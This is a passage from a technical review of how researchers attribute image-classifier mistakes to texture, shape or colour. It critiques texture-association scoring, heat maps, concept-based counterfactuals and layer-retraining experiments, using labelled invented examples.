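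In the invented example, 12 minibuses still come out as school buses after the grey paint. Here are two possible results for the control:

| | "School bus" after control | Only after control | Only after grey paint | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control hardly helps | 24 | 14 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Control helps too | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |

In the first case, removing the yellow clearly has an effect that a similar edit doesn't. In the second case, half of the improvement could come from disturbing the picture in any way, so the evidence that colour matters is weak, even though the first test still gives 0.008.

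Fröhlich and colleagues' test of maples and oaks doesn't include such a control. They changed the leaf colour in five photographs of each kind of tree. In the example they show, ResNet-50 had classified a maple as an oak, but classified it correctly after they recoloured its leaves. Recolouring the oaks consistently lowered the probability of "oak". The maple is better evidence, because general damage to a picture is unlikely to push the network towards the right answer. The drop for the oaks might only mean that the pictures looked odd. Leaf colour is a plausible explanation for the confusion between maples and oaks, but ten photographs are too few to tell how many of the mistakes it accounts for.

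The kind of colour edit also matters. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) found that, in three CNNs, the classes most sensitive to greyscale conversion were not the ones most sensitive to changes in saturation. A confusion that one colour edit doesn't affect might therefore change under another.

Removing colour can also correct mistakes in other kinds of model. *ColorBench* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures. Most of them did worse on most tasks without colour, but better on tasks built around colour illusions and colour mimicry, where the colours are misleading.

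### Linking textures to classes

Such a test is harder to run on texture, because no edit removes texture as cleanly as a program can change colour. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) therefore tried to measure the effect of texture in unedited photographs. They had noticed that photographs ResNet-50 misclassified as honeycombs showed unrelated objects with very similar surface patterns.

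They first identified which textures a network associates with which classes, using pictures of pure texture that Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*, had made with an image generator. The pictures cover 56 textures, such as striped, scaly and woven. The prompts combined every texture with the same list of colours and styles, so no texture is tied to a particular colour. A program then discarded pictures that had little fine detail, were nearly uniform or matched their prompt poorly. Nine people rated how well a sample of the pictures showed their textures, and the average score was 3.56 out of 5 before filtering and 3.72 after. The texture labels come from the prompts, so they don't depend on the classifier being tested.

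Hoak and colleagues ran 362,880 of these pictures through each network and combined the predictions into a Texture Association Value (TAV) for each pair of texture and class. The calculation starts with $N_{ij}$, the number of pictures of texture $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$, and has four parts.

The first part is the share of texture $i$'s pictures that the network assigns to class $j$:

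$$PT_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}$$

The second is the share of all the pictures assigned to class $j$ that have texture $i$:

$$PO_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}$$

The other two parts use entropy, a measure of how widely something is spread over the available options. It is 0 when everything falls on one option and largest when all options are equally common. $TH_i$ measures how widely texture $i$ is spread over the classes, and $OH_j$ how widely class $j$ is spread over the textures:

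$$TH_i = -\sum_j PT_{ij}\log PT_{ij} \qquad OH_j = -\sum_i PO_{ij}\log PO_{ij}$$

The association value multiplies the two shares by one minus each entropy, so that a texture which leads to many different classes gets a low score, and so does a class that attracts many different textures:

$$TAV_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i)\,PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j)$$

The formula as printed can produce negative factors, because one minus the entropy lies between 0 and 1 only if the entropy does. With 1,000 classes, ordinary entropy can reach 6.9 using natural logarithms and almost 10 using base 2, and the paper doesn't state which base it uses. Two negative factors would multiply to a positive number, which would favour pairs in which the texture and the class are both widely spread. The usual solution is to divide each entropy by its maximum, which is $\log m$ for $TH_i$ with $m$ classes and $\log n$ for $OH_j$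 with $n$ textures. Hoak and colleagues probably meant something like this, since they treat one minus the entropy as a measure of concentration.

A tiny invented example shows both the method and the problem. It has three textures with 100 pictures each, and a network that knows three classes:

| Texture | Assigned to honeycomb | Assigned to zebra | Assigned to doormat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honeycombed | 90 | 0 | 10 |
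| Striped | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Woven | 10 | 0 | 90 |

For woven and doormat, $PT$ is 90/100, or 0.9. $PO$ is 90/120, or 0.75, because the network also assigned 30 other pictures to "doormat". Divided by their maximum, the entropies are 0.30 for woven and 0.66 for doormat. The association value is then 0.9 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.34, or about 0.16. The full set is:

| Texture | Honeycomb | Zebra | Doormat |
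|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honeycombed | 0.402 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Striped | 0 | 0.436 | 0.006 |
| Woven | 0.005 | 0 | 0.163 |

With the printed formula and base-2 logarithms, the entropy for doormat would be 1.04. The association between woven and doormat would be about −0.015, even though the network assigns nine out of ten woven pictures to that class.

Most of the real associations make sense. ResNet-50 links grids with window screens and waffled textures with waffle irons. Its link between paisley patterns and aprons is more worrying, because an apron doesn't need to be paisley. More than 25,000 texture pictures, about 7% of the total, received a confident classification (over 96% probability). This is direct evidence that a texture without an object can be enough for a confident classification, though some of these pictures may also contain local shape, such as the cells of a honeycomb.

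### Assigning a texture to a photograph

The second step is to decide which texture an ordinary photograph contains. Hoak and colleagues compare the network's class probabilities for the photograph, $s(x)$, with each texture's row in the table of association values, and pick the texture whose row is most similar:

$$TID(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{s(x) \cdot TAV_i}{\lVert s(x)\rVert\,\lVert TAV_i\rVert}$$

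TID stands for Texture Identification. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a row, so the factor $1 - TH_i$ cancels out unless it is negative, in which case it would reverse the row's sign and make a good match look like a bad one.

Suppose the network in the small example assigns a photograph of a doormat probabilities of 0.7 for honeycomb, 0.1 for zebra and 0.2 for doormat. The similarities are 0.95 for honeycombed, 0.30 for woven and 0.14 for striped, so the method records the photograph as honeycombed.

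To check the method, ten computer science students each looked at 200 ImageNet validation photographs. For each photograph, they chose between the texture the method picked and three random others. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Agreement was above 90% for hairy and fluffy textures but only 13% for cobwebbed ones. The method labelled several photographs of snakes "flecked", which describes the scales, while the students chose "swirly", which describes the coiled body.

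Even 61% may be an overestimate. Students could choose more than one texture, which makes chance agreement more likely. If no texture seemed to fit, they had to choose the most probable one given everything else in the picture, so a student who recognised a dog could guess "hairy" from that alone. Most importantly, the students looked at ordinary validation photographs, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the network is wrong.

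Hoak and colleagues then found the dominant texture of each class, meaning the one that the method assigned to its photographs most often. They report three main results:

- Networks were much more accurate on photographs with the dominant texture of their class than on the rest. The paper gives the largest gap as 66% in some places and 67% in another, apparently in percentage points.
- Networks were also more confident when a photograph had the dominant texture of the class they predicted, by up to 40%.
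- In ImageNet-A, the test set picked from classifiers' failures, more than 90% of the photographs had a texture that did not match the dominant texture of their true class. In up to 60%, the texture matched the predicted class and not the true one.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, and ResNet-50's accuracy on them is 0.00%. Hoak and colleagues conclude that mismatched textures explain these mistakes. They tested seven other networks and got similar results.

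### Why the match is partly built in

The method infers the object's texture from the network's class probabilities, without examining the object's surface. But those probabilities are what the texture is supposed to explain.

The problem is clearest when the network is certain. If it gives class $c$ a probability of 1, the similarity for texture $i$ reduces to

$$\frac{TAV_{ic}}{\lVert TAV_i\rVert}$$

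This expression depends on the photograph only through the predicted class, so every photograph that the network confidently classifies as a doormat gets the same texture, whether the mat is woven, striped or plain rubber.

In the example above, the method recorded the doormat's texture as "honeycombed" because the network gave "honeycomb" a higher probability than "doormat". If the two probabilities had been swapped, the method would have recorded the same photograph as "woven", with a similarity of 0.96.

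This can produce an accuracy gap even when texture has no effect. Suppose the network is certain about each of 50 doormats, and classifies 40 correctly, 6 as honeycombs and 4 as zebras. The method assigns "woven" to the first 40, "honeycombed" to the next 6 and "striped" to the last 4. Accuracy is then 100% for the dominant texture and 0% for the others, even if all 50 mats are identical. Real gaps are smaller because many classes share a texture and networks are often uncertain.

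The results for ImageNet-A have the same problem. When a network is wrong about every photograph, the texture inferred from its prediction usually belongs to the wrong class. It can match the true class only if the two classes share a dominant texture. If the 56 textures were equally common and the classes unrelated, that would happen less than 2% of the time, so about 98% of the photographs would fail to match. Some textures are more common than others, which lowers the expected mismatch rate, but a rate of over 90% isn't surprising. It would be much the same if shape had caused all the network's mistakes.

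Circularity might also explain a pattern that puzzled Hoak and colleagues. The larger networks in a family had fewer textures per class:

| Network | Average number of textures per class |
|---|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 4.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.84 |

They suggest that larger networks may be less biased towards texture, or more strongly tied to a few specific textures. Accuracy may be a simpler explanation. Larger networks are usually more accurate, and if a network gives the same answer to more photographs of a class, the method will assign those photographs the same texture more often.

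To measure how much of the effect is built into the method, a researcher could shuffle the classes in the table of association values, so that "woven" might go with zebras and "striped" with honeycombs. Confident answers for one class would still all be matched to the same texture, even though the pairings would be meaningless. If the accuracy gap and the mismatch in ImageNet-A stayed about the same, they would not be evidence about texture.

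The objection doesn't apply to the first step, because the labels of the texture pictures come from the prompts. ResNet-50 does associate grids with window screens. But there is still no proof that the objects in misclassified photographs have the textures the method assigns to them, or that those textures led to the mistakes.

Hoak and colleagues didn't use a separate texture classifier because it would have needed training and could have added its own biases, and because they were more interested in how a network interprets textures than in naming them accurately. Their method is reasonable for that purpose, but a photograph doesn't necessarily contain a honeycombed texture just because a network responds to it as it does to honeycombed pictures.

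### What independent texture labels would settle

Labels from people who haven't seen the network's answers would avoid this circularity. Showing them only patches of the object's surface, without its outline, would also help, since the students may have guessed some textures from the object. A separate texture classifier could label far more photographs, but if it were another CNN it might make the same mistakes as the network under test, so people would still have to check a sample.

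The labels would make it possible to test a particular confusion pair. Suppose people label 400 photographs of doormats and find a honeycomb-like surface on 40 of them:

| Surface | Photographs | Classified as honeycomb | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honeycomb-like | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Anything else | 360 | 9 | 2.5% |

With these invented results, the texture would be strongly associated with the confusion. If both rates were about 5%, the texture explanation for this pair would be doubtful, even if the network's own probabilities supported it.

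On ImageNet-A, the labels would show how many photographs have the texture typical of the class the network predicted. For comparison, the researcher would need the same figure for correctly classified photographs of the same objects.

Even good labels would show only that the texture is associated with the mistake, because mats with a honeycomb-like surface might also differ from the others in colour. To show that the texture causes the mistake, the researcher would have to replace the surface of those 12 mats with a plain one, while keeping the outline and average colour. The researcher would then have to compare the number of mistakes this corrects with the number corrected by a control edit that leaves the texture in place.

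## Explaining a single mistake

Tests on a confusion pair need many photographs of the two classes. But often a researcher or doctor has only one misclassified image and wants to know what went wrong. Some methods mark the parts of the image that mattered most, and others look for a change that would correct the answer.

### Why a heat map can't separate texture, shape and colour

A heat map colours an image according to how much each region contributed to a class's score. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, works on the last convolutional layer of a CNN. In ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 filters on a 7-by-7 grid. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $z_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, then

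$$a_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k a_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The weight $a_k$ measures how strongly filter $k$ affects the score, and $M_{ij}$ is the heat at one position. The second sum adds up all the filters, so the heat doesn't show which ones responded. Suppose one filter responds to orange and another to streaks. The heat at a bird's breast is 4 whether they contribute 3 and 1 or 1 and 3.

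A sharper map would have the same limitation, because the breast's colour, texture and contours all occupy the same pixels. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture", where hiding either one hides nearly the same part of the picture. Heat maps can also look alike for right and wrong answers. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) shows maps that highlight the bird both when a network correctly predicts "Laysan albatross" and when it wrongly predicts "frigatebird".

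In *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow* (2020), Mishra, Imaizumi and colleagues used heat maps to attribute mistakes to shape and texture. They trained several ResNets on 7,259 photographs of ten skin conditions. The networks most often confused ulcers with tumours (about 32 mistakes on average) and pigmented macules (flat dark patches) with erythema (reddened skin), with about 27 mistakes.

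The researchers then made Grad-CAM maps for some of the mistakes. One network had classified a pigmented macule as erythema, and they attributed this to a shape bias, because erythema usually appears as contrasting patches. They attributed the confusion between ulcers and tumours to a texture bias.

The maps are compatible with these and other explanations. Erythema is red and macules are usually brown, so colour is at least as likely a cause, and it would produce heat in the same place on the maps. Classifying a greyscale copy would have been an easy first check. Mishra and colleagues did blur their test images, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 86.9% to 74.9%, but they did this to measure robustness, not to find out whether texture had caused particular mistakes.

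The minimal sets of pixels that Kelly and Chockler define have the same limitation. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network for each image to find such a set. For one picture of a jackfruit, keeping only these pixels raised the classifier's confidence from 62% to 92%. The researchers describe them as the characteristic texture of jackfruit, but the pixels also contain the fruit's colour and the outlines of its spikes.

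### Regions that support the wrong class or the right one

Zhang, Yin and Lee use a method called saliency partition to find out which regions of a misclassified image support the wrong answer. It works as follows:

1. Run the misclassified image and 20 correctly classified ones through the network, and record the features $h$ at each position in the last convolutional layer.
2. Weaken the features around one position at a time and measure how far the prediction $p$ falls. If $G_{ij}$ is a smooth bump centred on position $(i,j)$, the contribution of that position is

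$$s_{ij} = p(h) - p\big(h \odot (1 - G_{ij})\big)$$

3. Take the position with the largest contribution and replace its features with similar ones from the correctly classified images. The replacement should also raise the probability of the right class.
4. Repeat until the network gives the right answer, up to 100 times.
5. Compare the features before and after. Those that became weaker mark the regions that had sustained the wrong answer, and those that became stronger mark the regions that support the right one.

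In one example, a network classified a cactus wren as *Geococcyx*, the genus of roadrunners. According to the method, the head supported the wrong answer and the feet supported the right one. This is more useful than a map that highlights the whole bird, because it relates particular parts to the two classes. But the head could have resembled a roadrunner's because of its streaks, beak or colour. The replacement in step 3 swaps everything the network has recorded at that position, so it can't show which of these was responsible.

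Zhang, Yin and Lee also tested their regions by gradually blurring images, starting with the most important pixels, and by restoring blurred images in the same order. Their method did better than twelve others in both tests with ResNet-50 on bird photographs. This is good evidence that it finds regions that affect the network's output.

### Correcting a mistake by changing concepts

A counterfactual explanation is a change to an image, or to the network's representation of it, that would have changed the prediction. The redrawn brambling with the orange chest is one example. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) change the network's internal features instead of the image, moving them along directions that represent named concepts.

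To find the direction for "stripes", they run 100 images with stripes and 100 without through the network and record its features just before the final class scores. They then fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction $c_i$ at right angles to this boundary points towards more stripes. Their list for natural photographs had 170 concepts: objects such as a mirror, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blurriness and greenness. They dropped two for which the boundary classified fewer than 70% of new images correctly.

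The method then looks for a small set of concept changes that corrects the mistake. Let $b(x)$ be the features of the misclassified image, $y$ the right class, and $w_i$ the amount of concept $i$ to add. One unit is the largest amount found in the images used to learn the concept, and $\tilde{c}_i$ is the direction scaled to that length. The method minimises

$$-\log p_y\left(b(x) + \sum_i w_i\tilde{c}_i\right) + \alpha\sum_i |w_i| + \beta\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

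The first term is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. The other two terms penalise changes, and the $\alpha$ term pushes most of the amounts to exactly zero. Abid and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.01.

They also limit each amount. The method can't add a concept that the image already has or remove one that it lacks. If $m_i$ is the image's distance from the concept's boundary (negative if the concept is absent) and $d_i$ is the largest distance found in the images used to learn it, the upper limit is

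$$w_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i > 0 \\ \dfrac{d_i - m_i}{d_i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A network had classified a zebra as an African hunting dog. "Stripes" had a large positive amount, so adding stripes would help correct the mistake, as would reducing "polka dots" or "dogness".

In an invented example, a network mistakes an image of a brambling for a junco. Its raw score for brambling is 1 lower than its score for junco, and no other class matters. One unit of "orange" would raise the brambling score by 2 relative to the junco score, and one unit of "streaks" would raise it by 0.4. The image lacks both concepts, and its distance from the boundary for orange is −0.2 units, so the limit for orange is 1.2. A conical beak would also help, but the bird already has one, so the limit for that concept is zero.

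| Change | Probability of brambling | Prediction term | Penalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27% | 1.313 | 0 | 1.313 |
| 1 unit of streaks | 35% | 1.037 | 0.110 | 1.147 |
| 1.2 units of orange | 80% | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.352 |
| Both | 86% | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.389 |

Orange alone has the lowest total, so the explanation is that the bird had too little orange. This explanation partly depends on the penalty. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, adding some streaks would lower the total further, and the explanation would include texture as well as colour. The method also goes beyond the smallest correction, since half a unit of orange would already bring the two classes level.

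### Tests with a known cause

It is usually impossible to tell whether an explanation of a single mistake is right, because nobody knows the real cause. *CE-FAM* (2025), for example, calculates how much each concept contributes to a prediction. In one case, it finds that "yellow", a trait of goldfinches, counts strongly against "indigo bunting". This is plausible, but the researchers had no correct values to compare the contributions with, so they had to judge them by eye.

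Abid and colleagues tested explanations on mistakes whose cause they had planted. They trained 20 networks on pictures of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, and in each training set one animal appeared only with a particular object or setting. One network, for example, saw dogs only in snow, so when it misclassified a dog without snow, the right explanation was the missing snow. For each network, they explained 50 such mistakes and checked whether the planted concept was among the top three concepts in the explanation.

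| Method | Planted concept in top three | Average median rank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% | 1.85 |
| The same, testing one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% | 4.63 |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on a network without the flaw | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

In the fourth row, the photographs were the same, but the network had not learned to depend on snow, and the method rarely named "snow". This shows that the method doesn't just list whatever is missing from the picture.

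The limits on each amount also helped in another test, where half of the dogs in the training pictures appeared with water and half with a bed. The simpler version, which tests one concept at a time, listed missing water as a reason for a mistake even when the picture contained water. The full method ranked water lower.

However, the planted causes were objects and surroundings, so these results don't show how well the method identifies mistakes caused by an object's own texture, shape or colour. The closest test used a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, which the researchers gradually turned grey. As the probability of "Granny Smith" fell, the score for "greenness" rose. The loss of colour was certainly the cause, but the test doesn't show whether the "greenness" score would stay low if something else, such as a missing stalk, had caused the mistake.

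The method can only attribute a mistake to concepts on its list. When Abid and colleagues left the planted concept off the list, the method returned similar concepts or ones that often occur with it. These may be useful hints if the missing concept is snow, but they could be misleading if it is part of an object's appearance. For example, if the list includes "stripes" but no concept for the outline of a horse, the method could attribute a mistake about shape to texture.

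The researchers also explained the mistakes of a dermatology classifier. In 23 of 24 misclassified images of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. This explanation is plausible because the training set had only 24 images of the condition on the darkest skin tones, compared with 259 on the lightest. But the classifier's overall accuracy was 20%, so it might have misclassified many of these images whatever the skin tone.

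### Explanations in words

Yamauchi and colleagues' method, called FaithTrace, uses written phrases instead of example images. A linear map converts the classifier's features $h$ into CLIP's embedding space, where the method can compare them with text. If $s_t$ is the similarity between the image and phrase $t$, the method finds the direction in which a small change to the features would increase this similarity fastest, and calculates how quickly the class's raw score rises in that direction:

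$$v_t = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial h} \qquad I_t = \nabla_h z_c \cdot \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

This rate of change, $I_t$, is a directional derivative, and the explanation consists of the phrases with the largest values. Each prediction has 130 candidate phrases. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model from OpenAI, generates 100 from the name of the predicted class, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also accepts images, generates 30 from the class name and the picture. For a photograph classified as a brambling, the top phrase was "orange mottled plumage".

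The researchers tested the method on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. These are the results for ResNet-50, using the top three phrases for each image:

| Method | Average influence | Phrases with negative influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| FaithTrace | 0.069 | 0.7% |
| TEXTER | 0.035 | 18.3% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.021 | 25.3% |
| Random choice | −0.027 | 71.3% |

TEXTER and Text-To-Concept are earlier methods that choose phrases by their similarity to the image or to a picture of its important features. Yamauchi and colleagues show that such phrases often have little to do with the class score. But their own method, FaithTrace, wins this test almost by definition, because it picks the phrases with the most influence, which is what the test measures. FaithTrace also won when they moved the features by larger amounts along the same directions, but neither test changes the photograph.

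In the researchers' main example, a network misclassified a jay as a little blue heron. FaithTrace's top phrase was "wetland habitat", while the earlier methods gave "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the researchers concluded that the background had caused the mistake.

That may be right, but the calculation doesn't establish it. A positive influence means that making the features more like a wetland would raise the score for "little blue heron", not that the wetland in this picture made the score high. In a standard ResNet, the step from the final features to the class scores is linear, so $\nabla_h z_c$ is the same for every photograph. The photograph affects the result only through the direction $v_t$ and the list of candidates. "Wetland habitat" could therefore rank highly for many heron predictions, including some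 that the network made because of the bird's blue feathers. Replacing the background in one copy of the photograph and recolouring the jay in another would help to separate the two explanations.

Tests with planted errors give another reason for caution. An older score that also measures the effect of a very small step along a concept's direction ranked the planted concept in the top three for only 0.3% of the images. Abid and colleagues, who ran the tests, point out that this score was designed for whole classes, not single images. FaithTrace obtains its directions differently and might do much better, but it needs a test of this kind.

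### How the methods compare

| Method | Can it name texture, shape or colour? | Does it need a list of concepts? | Did anyone check it by altering images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, as used by Mishra and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Saliency partition | No, only regions | No, but it needs correctly classified images | Yes, by blurring, which tests only the location |
| Conceptual counterfactuals | Texture and colour, and shape if someone adds suitable concepts | Yes, with example images | Yes, for colour, by turning an apple grey |
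| FaithTrace | Yes, but one phrase may combine them | Yes, but other models write it | No, only by altering features |

The methods that can name a feature depend on a list of concepts, so they can give a wrong explanation when a concept is missing from the list. Saliency partition avoids this problem because it doesn't name features. It could be a sensible first step, since a researcher who knows that the head is responsible for the mistake can then recolour or blur only the head.

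### Overlapping concepts and misleading edits

Concepts that often occur together are hard to separate inside a network. If most of the example images for "orange" show streaked birds, the direction for orange will partly point towards streaks. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving the features one step along "orange" also moves them 0.6 of a step along "streaks", but the explanation attributes the whole effect to colour.

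Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, erase concepts from a network's features and look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. One of their procedures is designed to keep all other concepts at the same strength, but they acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter others in practice.

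They also found that a single mistake can have many valid explanations. For satellite images of lakes that a VGG-19 had classified as pasture, one search found an average of 665 minimal sets of concepts per image, drawn from a list of only 200 concepts. Erasing any one of these sets would change the classifier's answer. Abid and colleagues' method returns one solution, so it doesn't show how many others would have worked.

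A concept can also contribute to a wrong answer without explaining it. *FaCT* (2025) describes a basketball photograph that a network classified as volleyball and traces the mistake to four concepts, including "jersey", that raised the scores of both classes. But if "jersey" raised both scores equally, it had no effect on the choice between the two classes. To explain the mistake, a researcher needs to find what raised the "volleyball" score more than the "basketball" score.

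Many concepts combine several visual features. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) follows the misclassification of a tiger cat as a boxer dog through a network's layers, using concepts such as "striped feline face", which is partly texture and partly shape. In *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), researchers corrected one aircraft error by deleting a concept that included both the tail's colour and its shape. The correction shows that the tail mattered, but not whether its colour or its shape was responsible. Even a phrase that seems to be about colour can also involve texture. When Yamauchi and colleagues generated pictures to show how a network represented "vibrant blue plumage", the pictures emphasised feather-like structures as well as blue.

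Altering the image instead of the features can introduce another error. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) generate a series of pictures in which an object gradually changes from one class to another. They take the classifier's features for the original image, move them across the boundary between the two classes, and train a generator to draw each step. When they simply rewarded the generator for staying close to the original picture, it learned to change the classification with noise too faint to see. So if a redrawn brambling has a slightly more orange chest and the network now classifies it correctly, the cause may be the noise rather than the orange. Chowdhury and colleagues changed the training to discourage such noise. Another safeguard is to make the same colour change with an ordinary image editor and see whether the prediction still changes.

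Explanations in words can also seem more convincing than they should. FaithTrace's language models are given the name of the predicted class and generate features that distinguish it. For the jay, these were features of a little blue heron, so the explanation was likely to include a phrase that suits herons, regardless of what had caused the mistake. The list wasn't designed to include features of jays, such as a short beak, whose absence might have explained why the network missed the right answer.

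A stricter test would cause errors by changing the object's own appearance in the training images. Researchers could train one network on bears that all have a blue tint, another on bears with an unusual coat pattern, and a third on bears with an altered outline, then show each network ordinary bears. They would know the cause of most of the new mistakes, and could count how often each method identified the right feature and how often it identified one of the other two.

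## Checking an attribution by trying to fix the errors

If a feature causes a group of errors, changing how the network handles that feature should remove them. If one part of the network causes them, retraining that part should remove them too. To support either attribution, the change has to remove more errors than a comparable change elsewhere, because almost any retraining corrects some mistakes and introduces others. Counting only the corrections could therefore support nearly any explanation.

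Some researchers retrain only the layers they think cause the errors, while others retrain the whole network on images in which the suspected feature no longer reveals the class.

### Blaming layers for particular mistakes

In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) tried to repair selected layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network had misclassified 452 of the 10,000 test photographs. The preprint, by a single author at the company We Label Data, is mostly about a faster way to train networks.

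Pasichnyk divided the network into seven groups of layers and measured the gradient of each group on the 452 errors. If $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and $\theta_g$ stands for the weights in group $g$, the size of the gradient is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_g} \right\rVert$$

A large value means that small changes to those weights would change the loss a lot.

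| Layer group | Assumed role | Gradient on errors |
|---|---|---:|
| Block 3 | Shapes and parts | 10.56 |
| First convolution | Textures and edges | 9.14 |
| Block 2 | Patterns | 8.58 |
| Block 1 | Very early features | 7.43 |
| Block 4 | High-level features | 7.38 |
| First normalisation | Rescaling | 4.99 |
| Final classifier | Class scores | 0.86 |

Pasichnyk flagged the groups above the median as "problem layers". With seven groups, this rule picks out three whether or not the errors are concentrated anywhere, and the gap between the third and fourth groups is only about 15%.

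The gradients also come only from misclassified images. A layer with a large gradient on these images might have a relatively large one on correctly classified images too, in which case the ranking would reflect the network's design and not the cause of its mistakes. A second ResNet-18, trained with a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), made many more errors but had the same three problem layers. Pasichnyk takes this as a sign that the method finds weaknesses in the architecture, but it could equally mean that the ranking has little to do with which images a network gets wrong.

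The next step was to give each common confusion pair a layer and a visual cause:

| True class | Predicted class | Layer group | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Dog | First convolution | Brown texture |
| Horse | Bird | First convolution | Green background |
| Cat | Bird | Block 2 | Compact silhouette |
| Ship | Aeroplane | Block 2 | Horizontal shape |
| Cat | Dog | Block 3 | Face shape and furry texture |

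These explanations, which Pasichnyk describes as causal, depend on the assumed roles of the layers. The gradients in the first table are for all 452 errors together, so they can't link deer to the first convolution or ships to block 2. Pasichnyk also applies the roles inconsistently. Block 2 is supposed to handle patterns, but Pasichnyk attributes two confusions about outlines to it. Block 3 is supposed to handle shapes and parts, but Pasichnyk links it to fur and, in another case, to a colour confusion between frogs and dogs.

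"Brown texture" also combines two features, colour and texture. The filters in the first convolution cover only three by three pixels, which is enough to detect brown but too small an area to show much of a coat's texture. Even if the first layer did cause the model to misclassify the deer, colour would be at least as likely a reason as texture.

Pasichnyk didn't test any of these causes on altered images. Recolouring the deer and classifying them again would have directly tested the first cause, and replacing the green behind the horses would have tested the second.

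### Retraining the suspected layers

To repair the network, Pasichnyk froze all of it except the three flagged groups and trained those for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data). This corrected 55 errors and created 49 new ones, so the total fell from 452 to 446 and accuracy rose from 95.48% to 95.54%.

This evidence is weak, according to the paired test used earlier for the minibuses. If retraining were as likely to correct the classifier's answer on a photograph as to make it wrong, a split at least as uneven as 55 to 49 would happen about 62% of the time.

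Even 55 corrections is a small number for this network. Pasichnyk also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with a different momentum schedule (momentum controls how much earlier updates affect later ones). This second network correctly classified 172 of the 452 photographs that the first got wrong, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower. Many of the errors therefore depend on the details of training, and some would probably disappear after any further training.

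The network also had little left to learn from its training photographs. The training loss was already 0.0018 in the first epoch of the repair, which means the network was classifying nearly all of the photographs correctly and with high confidence. The procedure did not direct the network towards deer, brown coats or green backgrounds.

Pasichnyk lists a deer among the corrected photographs and again attributes the mistake to brown texture in the first convolution. But the repair also changed blocks 2 and 3, so any of the three changes could have corrected it. Even if retraining the first convolution alone had worked, it would have shown only that the layer mattered, not that brown texture did, because the layer also responds to edges and to every other colour.

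### Trying every set of three layers

An earlier version of the preprint presented the repair as evidence that the gradients identify which layers to retrain. Pasichnyk then tested this claim properly. There are only 35 ways to choose three groups from seven, so the new version reports the same repair for all of them, starting from a network with 453 errors:

| Rank | Retrained groups | Errors fixed minus new errors |
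|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | First convolution, first normalisation, block 3 | +18 |
| 2 | First normalisation, block 3, block 4 | +15 |
| 3 | First convolution, first normalisation, block 2 | +14 |
| 11 | First convolution, block 2, block 3 (the flagged groups) | +7 |
| 33 | First normalisation, block 1, block 4 | −13 |
| 34 | First normalisation, block 4, final classifier | −14 |
| 35 | Block 1, block 4, final classifier | −20 |

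The flagged groups came 11th. A random choice would do at least as well 11 times out of 35, a p-value of 0.31. Pasichnyk withdrew the original claim and recommends that anyone who claims to have found the right layers compare them with the alternatives in this way.

The comparison also shows how easily one good result can mislead. In the earlier experiments, a rival method had chosen the first normalisation and blocks 2 and 3. Retraining these three groups corrected 62 errors and created 40, a net gain of 22, with a p-value of about 0.04 when taken on its own. When Pasichnyk retrained the same groups as part of the full comparison, the net gain was 9.

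Pasichnyk argues that two weaker findings still hold. The first is that block 3, which had the largest gradient, seems worth retraining. The 15 sets that include it had an average net gain of 6.2, while the 20 sets without it had an average net loss of 1.4.

The second is that layers with small gradients should not be retrained. The three groups with the smallest gradients, retrained together, ranked 34th. Pasichnyk calls this signal reliable, but two results in the table give reason to doubt it. The first normalisation has the second-smallest gradient, yet it is in all three of the best sets. Block 4 is in the three worst sets but also in the second best.

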